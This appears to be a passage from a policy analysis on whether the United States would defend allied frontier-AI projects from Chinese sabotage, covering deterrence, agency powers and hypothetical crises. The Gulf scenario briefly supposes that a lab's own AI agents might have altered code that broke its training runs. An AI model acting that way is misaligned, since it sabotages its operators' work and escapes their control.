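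China might also object more to the supervised project than to the original one. Belfield expects China to object less to a joint project. An American president would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to agree to it, and the information that members shared about training runs could reassure Beijing. This argument, like Mueller's similar suggestion, depends on whether the allies can restrain Washington. In Belfield's plan, the allies mostly advise Washington, and the partnership is supposed to have a clear lead over China while denying it the best chips. An allied veto would reassure Beijing more, but Washington would be very reluctant to grant one.

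A weak European lab poses little threat to China until Washington can use its models and compute. Suppose the bargain alarms China enough to lower the project's chance of surviving without protection from 0.3 to 0.2. If the risk of a broken promise is still 40 per cent, the chance of survival under the bargain is 0.5, and s has to be more than 60 per cent. The coalition might then do better to refuse, particularly if Washington also wanted to cap the project's capability.

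### Would a vague promise be enough?

Washington could avoid some of these difficulties by leaving its intentions unclear, as it has long done over Taiwan. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends partial ambiguity for protecting American AI. Officials would have a detailed, largely secret plan for responding to theft or sabotage, with measures such as sanctions, but would make a short and deliberately less specific public statement. The proposal doesn't cover allies' AI, but the same approach could apply to it.

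Ambiguity leaves the president free to decide after seeing the attack. If the United States instead named the allied AI projects it would defend, China could conclude that the others were safe to attack. In January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defensive line in Asia that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June, though historians disagree about how much the speech mattered.

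A vague threat may be enough when the rival has little to gain. Suppose China would gain 2 by wrecking the project and lose 10 if the United States retaliated. It should hold back if it thinks retaliation is more than 20 per cent likely, and a vague threat might well persuade it of that. If the project approached an intelligence recursion and China's gain rose to 6, China would have to think retaliation was more than 60 per cent likely. A vague threat would therefore be least likely to deter China when the project alarmed it most.

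Covert sabotage is even harder to deter. If investigators had only a 50 per cent chance of identifying China, the required chance of retaliation would double, to 40 per cent for the smaller gain and 120 per cent for the larger. Since 120 per cent is impossible, even a certain promise to retaliate would fail to deter sabotage for the larger gain. Washington would then have to threaten a heavier punishment or rely on denial.

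Ambiguity would also leave the ally unsure whether its concessions had secured any protection. American officials could give it precise assurances in private while staying vague in public, but the Moonshot's first members would have 29 governments between them, and one would probably leak the terms. China would then know how much sabotage it could attempt without triggering the response Washington had promised.

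## Who in Washington would decide, and what would each want?

Different people in Washington hold the power to help an ally's AI project and the power to hurt it. Only the president, or someone acting on the president's orders, can threaten China with force, while the commerce secretary can cut off the project's chip supply by sending a letter.

### The president and the White House staff

The Constitution makes the president commander of the armed forces. Presidents of both parties have bombed other countries without a vote in Congress, as Obama did in Libya in 2011 and Trump did when he struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must tell Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves. Sixty days is long enough for a missile strike, and a president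 can make threats without Congress's approval.

No treaty compels the president to commit to protecting an ally's AI project. Cook's *NATO chief faces challenge at summit as Trump demands loyalty* quotes the memoir of Jens Stoltenberg, a former NATO secretary general, about a 2018 summit that Trump almost walked out of. Stoltenberg concluded that NATO's guarantee isn't worth much once an American president disowns it.

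On the record, Trump talks about allies mostly in terms of what they do for the United States. On 24 June 2026, after complaining again that they had stayed out of the Iran war, he said, "I just want loyalty", according to PBS's *What to know about NATO's summit in Turkey*. FPRI's *From Greenland to Spain* (2026) argues that Turkey, the NATO member that most allies distrust, may now have privileged access to Washington because President Erdogan knows how to flatter Trump and trade favours with him.

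The White House judges allies in much the same way on AI. Axios reported in July that shared values and security interests were no longer enough, and that partners now had to show how they could help the United States win the AI race. It described Europe as a restraint on American companies, an indispensable partner and a competitor. Trump told Axios that the United States was leading everybody "by a lot" and that Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially". A successful European frontier lab would counter his criticism of European entrepreneurship, but it would also narrow the American lead.

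It has been hard to say who handles AI for the president. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), published in mid-June, describes a team still being improvised. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had both helped design the administration's AI policy, but Sacks had stepped back and Krishnan was about to leave. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was quarrelling with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had taken little part in AI policy before Bessent persuaded her that Anthropic's Mythos could endanger the financial system. An ally that negotiated conditional protection with one of these people might have found someone else in charge by autumn.

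### The Super Intelligence Force and the spy agencies

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members, who are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from State or Commerce. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, and its job is to coordinate federal work on AI to keep the United States in the lead. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers it would have. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new brief as domestic technology and economic policy, which would leave out defending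 a laboratory in Paris.

Clayton's original job, director of national intelligence, matters more here because the intelligence agencies would have to say who had attacked. He took office only in August, after a career in law and financial regulation, and he cannot order the agencies to agree. Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative plan for the presidency, criticizes the law creating the post for leaving its authority vague and the CIA largely independent. When Trump chose Clayton in June, an official said the president wanted a smaller office that coordinated the other 17 agencies, according to Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* (2026).

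The agencies also have instructions to watch foreign AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum on military AI, requires the director to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI that threatens American security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". It does not exempt allies. An analyst could easily decide that the Moonshot threatened American competitiveness, so the agencies that would investigate an attack on the project might already be spying on it.

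The CIA could carry out a deniable response, but only after the president signed a written finding that the operation was necessary. The White House would normally have to tell the congressional intelligence committees, or at least eight senior members of Congress in the most sensitive cases.

### Why Commerce can act first

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the basis for most American controls on chips and other goods with civilian uses, and the Commerce Department administers them. The law exempts decisions about these controls from the usual requirement to consult the public and from most court review. When a company applies for an ordinary licence, officials from State, Defense and Energy can object, and a serious dispute can reach the president. The letter that shut down Fable 5 in June did not go through that process.

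Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter that cut off allies' access. A week later, he was leading talks at the edge of the G7 summit about giving them wider access to advanced models. His standing in the White House rose as a result, after a period in which colleagues had thought he would soon leave. A senior official told Axios that he was "fixing a problem". After the controls ended, Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

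Lutnick could act quickly partly because an export control is an order to an American company, which has to obey American law. The order doesn't risk a military response, and the department can cancel it within weeks if it turns out to be a mistake. China can respond to a threat of force with force of its own, and the president cannot withdraw the threat without some loss of reputation. This difference would probably persist under any president. One department could therefore damage an allied project quickly and on its own, while several departments and the president would have to agree before the United States defended it.

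The Treasury falls somewhere in between. It can freeze the assets of foreign hackers under a national emergency that Obama declared in 2015 and his successors have renewed. It used that power against Iran's intelligence ministry after the cyberattack on Albania. These sanctions need no new law and carry little risk of war, but they would have little effect on a Chinese intelligence officer with no money in America.

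### What Defense and State could do

Military orders run from the president through the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to the regional commanders. American units may always defend themselves, but under their standing rules only the president or the secretary can authorise them to defend foreign forces, citizens or property. An American air-defence crew stationed beside a Dutch data centre would therefore need permission from one of them before defending it.

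Congress gave the Pentagon more freedom online with a 2018 law that lets its hackers respond to campaigns by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea against the government or people of the United States. An attack on OpenAI's systems in Abu Dhabi might well qualify. The law does not obviously cover an attack on a lab owned only by Europeans, so the president would have to approve a response on other grounds.

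The memorandum makes a similar distinction. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies" by sharing intelligence, helping to vet staff, and improving physical and cyber security for "our Nation's data centers". Allies appear only in a later passage, which directs the secretary of state to write a strategy for working with them and share some of the intelligence on foreign AI. The memorandum is addressed to 15 officials, but not to Lutnick, whose department controls the chips.

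Another passage, which might interest the allies, requires the US armed forces to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system they depend on. Leicht uses the same reasoning to argue for the Moonshot.

Outside government, some of the administration's supporters also think about protection in national terms. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) warns in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that China may start deleting American laboratories' training checkpoints or taking their data centres offline, and urges Washington to go on the offensive.

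Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, has come closest to commenting on a project like the Moonshot. According to the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, he wrote on X on 14 July that middle powers had no coherent basis for alignment and that efforts to build a joint strategy misunderstood international relations. He was not discussing AI in particular, but an official who holds that view would probably expect a coalition of middle powers to fail at building frontier AI, and might see little reason to defend its project.

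In the same collection, Carrie Lee replies that Washington is creating the movement it dislikes, because allies it bullies will buy from their own industries, leaving the United States with neither leadership nor leverage. Sharinee Jagtiani thinks Washington should welcome allies that build their own technology, because they share the burden, just as they do when they buy more tanks, and many of them have joined Pax Silica anyway.

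The State Department would handle the diplomacy and license any sale of air-defence missiles to the ally. Its clearest position is still Helberg's preference for allies who build on American technology. It has no forces or chips to offer, so its influence depends on whether the president listens to the secretary.

### A summit that avoided the subject

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Fable 5 came back. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* reaffirms an "ironclad commitment" to collective defence. Its only mention of AI is half a sentence saying that members are developing a shared cloud for warfighting and "adopting powerful AI models". It does not address who may build such models or who would defend the sites where they are built.

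The silence was deliberate. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead cyber policy at NATO, said that allies avoid formally discussing topics they disagree on, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*. The State Department's cyber bureau was being reorganised and sent nobody. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat who leaves the Senate in January, went partly to promise that the United States would not "alienate" allies over access to models.

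The leaders did agree to invest over $40 billion in defences against drones over the next five years (NATO, 2026). These could help a data centre more than a declaration would, and governments could put some of them around their AI clusters without asking Washington to promise anything.

The American military presence behind the guarantee is less certain. Just before the summit, the Pentagon announced a six-month review of its forces in Europe, covering how well Europeans defend themselves and whether they give American forces full use of their bases and airspace. Steptoe's *NATO's 2026 Ankara Summit Projects Conflict Rather Than Unity* adds that Washington had already withdrawn some capabilities reserved for NATO operations. Allies in Asia and the Pacific got even less attention. Kyiv Independent's *US reportedly presses allies to block Ukraine from full participation* cites diplomats who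 said in February that the United States opposed inviting Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea to the formal meetings.

### Are allies worth the risk?

These decisions reflect an older dispute over whether alliances make the United States stronger or merely more likely to end up at war. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) concerns the global intelligence networks that the United States built, and warns that allies are moving towards more autonomy. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* argues instead that the United States has too many alliances, some of them tied to conditions that no longer exist, and would do better with flexible arrangements on particular issues.

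*Legacy or Liability?* (Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an audit for the Carnegie Endowment, assessed how much each of seven treaty allies could contribute to eight American goals in the competition with China, how willing each was to contribute, and how likely each was to drag the United States into a war. Japan came out best. It could help with all eight goals, was very important for seven, and carried little risk. Australia offered less, also at low risk. South Korea makes valuable chips but could involve the United States in a war with North Korea and then China. The Philippines is usefully located but has a dangerous dispute in the South China Sea. Britain, France and Germany could do little militarily in Asia but a good deal in technology and diplomacy.

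The audit acknowledges that its ratings are subjective. They cover only China, so France gets no credit for defending Europe. The audit also omits the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines.

None of the eight goals is for an ally to have its own frontier AI. A European lab would serve these goals only by keeping technology away from China or helping to develop weapons. Chivvis and colleagues also write that very few experts would let China "(or any country)" gain the upper hand in AI. If they meant "any country" literally, that includes allies such as France.

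A frontier project could change the risk ratings too. Australia looks safe partly because it has no quarrel with China that seems likely to start a war. If the Moonshot put its largest cluster in Queensland, that might create one. This is an inference, since the audit doesn't cover AI projects as targets.

Chivvis and colleagues argue that even a small chance of entrapment in a war with China is too serious to dismiss, though sceptics say entrapment has seldom happened in recent decades. They think the danger may grow as American power declines, because rivals would start more crises and Washington might take risks it would once have refused, to prove that its promises still held. A president could therefore defend a project of little value for fear of looking weak. On balance, Chivvis and colleagues still favour keeping the alliances, but they criticise the right for counting only military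 power and the left for playing down the costs.

### What changes in January 2027?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Their committee chairs can then call Lutnick to explain his next letter, demand the documents behind it, and add conditions to the bills that fund his department and the Pentagon. A Democratic Senate can also reject the president's nominees.

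Congress has shown that it can influence who holds these jobs. In June the House, still under Republican control, rejected an extension of a major surveillance law, 198 to 218, after Trump insisted on Bill Pulte as director of national intelligence. Trump picked Clayton the same day.

Congress has also tried to protect the alliances. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Another, from 2025, restricts cuts that would take American forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days. Both laws make it harder for a president to abandon an ally formally, but neither can make him respond to a missile attack on one.

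The new majority could not easily take away Commerce's powers either, because Trump could veto the bill and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. The same problem limits its control over war. When both houses voted in 2020 to stop Trump from fighting Iran without their approval, he vetoed the resolution, and the Senate failed to override him.

Democrats may also have conflicting aims. Many would like to reassure allies after the events of 2026, but most of them also voted for that 2020 resolution. If China struck a European cluster, the same members could demand both that Trump stand by the ally and that he ask their permission before using force.

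### An open threat against Britain

The next two cases are inference. They apply the powers and positions described above to events that have not happened.

Suppose that in the spring of 2027 China announces that it will disable a new British frontier project unless Britain shuts it down. Britain would be very well placed to ask the United States for help. It belongs to NATO, hosts American bases and has nuclear weapons, and the Carnegie audit rates it the most important of the seven allies for developing weapons with the United States, including military uses of AI.

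The intelligence agencies would have little to do, because China has made the threat in public. The British prime minister would phone Trump the same day. Hegseth's staff would prepare options, such as sending air defences or a warship, and Colby would probably ask what Britain was doing to defend itself. The State Department would draft a warning to Beijing. Britain could request consultations at NATO, but the American ambassador there would wait for instructions from the White House.

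Trump would make the decision, perhaps before his advisers had met. He might remember whether Britain had let American bombers use its bases against Iran, or repeat the complaint he made to Axios that Britain refuses to exploit its North Sea energy. The most likely result is a strong but vague public warning to China and a private request to Britain for something in return. Congress would pass a nonbinding resolution of support within days.

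Commerce could still undo part of this. If Lutnick held back the project's next chip delivery while Trump promised to stand by Britain, Beijing would have good reason to wonder which of them spoke for the United States.

### Suspected sabotage in the Gulf

Suppose training runs keep failing at an Emirati frontier project in Abu Dhabi, and after two months its engineers find altered code and suspect China. The Emirates has no treaty to invoke and no wreckage to show the public.

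The Emirati government would ask for technical help, and a team from Cyber Command, the Pentagon's hacking force, might fly out to search the network. The team would first have to rule out an ordinary bug and the project's own AI agents as causes. The spy agencies would then compare evidence and might disagree. Clayton would have to present a common view to the president while also running a task force meant to keep America ahead.

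Before anyone punishes China, the lab has to recognise the sabotage, the agencies have to identify the culprit, and senior officials have to think a response worthwhile. If each step has a 70 per cent chance, the chance of a response is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. The British case needs only the last step.

The agencies would probably settle the matter themselves, with a classified assessment made with moderate confidence and some quiet help for the Emirates. Trump might hear about it in a briefing and never have to make a decision. Commerce would have its own reason to act if Chinese hackers had been inside the cluster for two months. Lutnick could suspend the Emirates' licence-free access to chips until somebody proved the site was secure. The first visible American response to the sabotage would then be a penalty on the Emirates.
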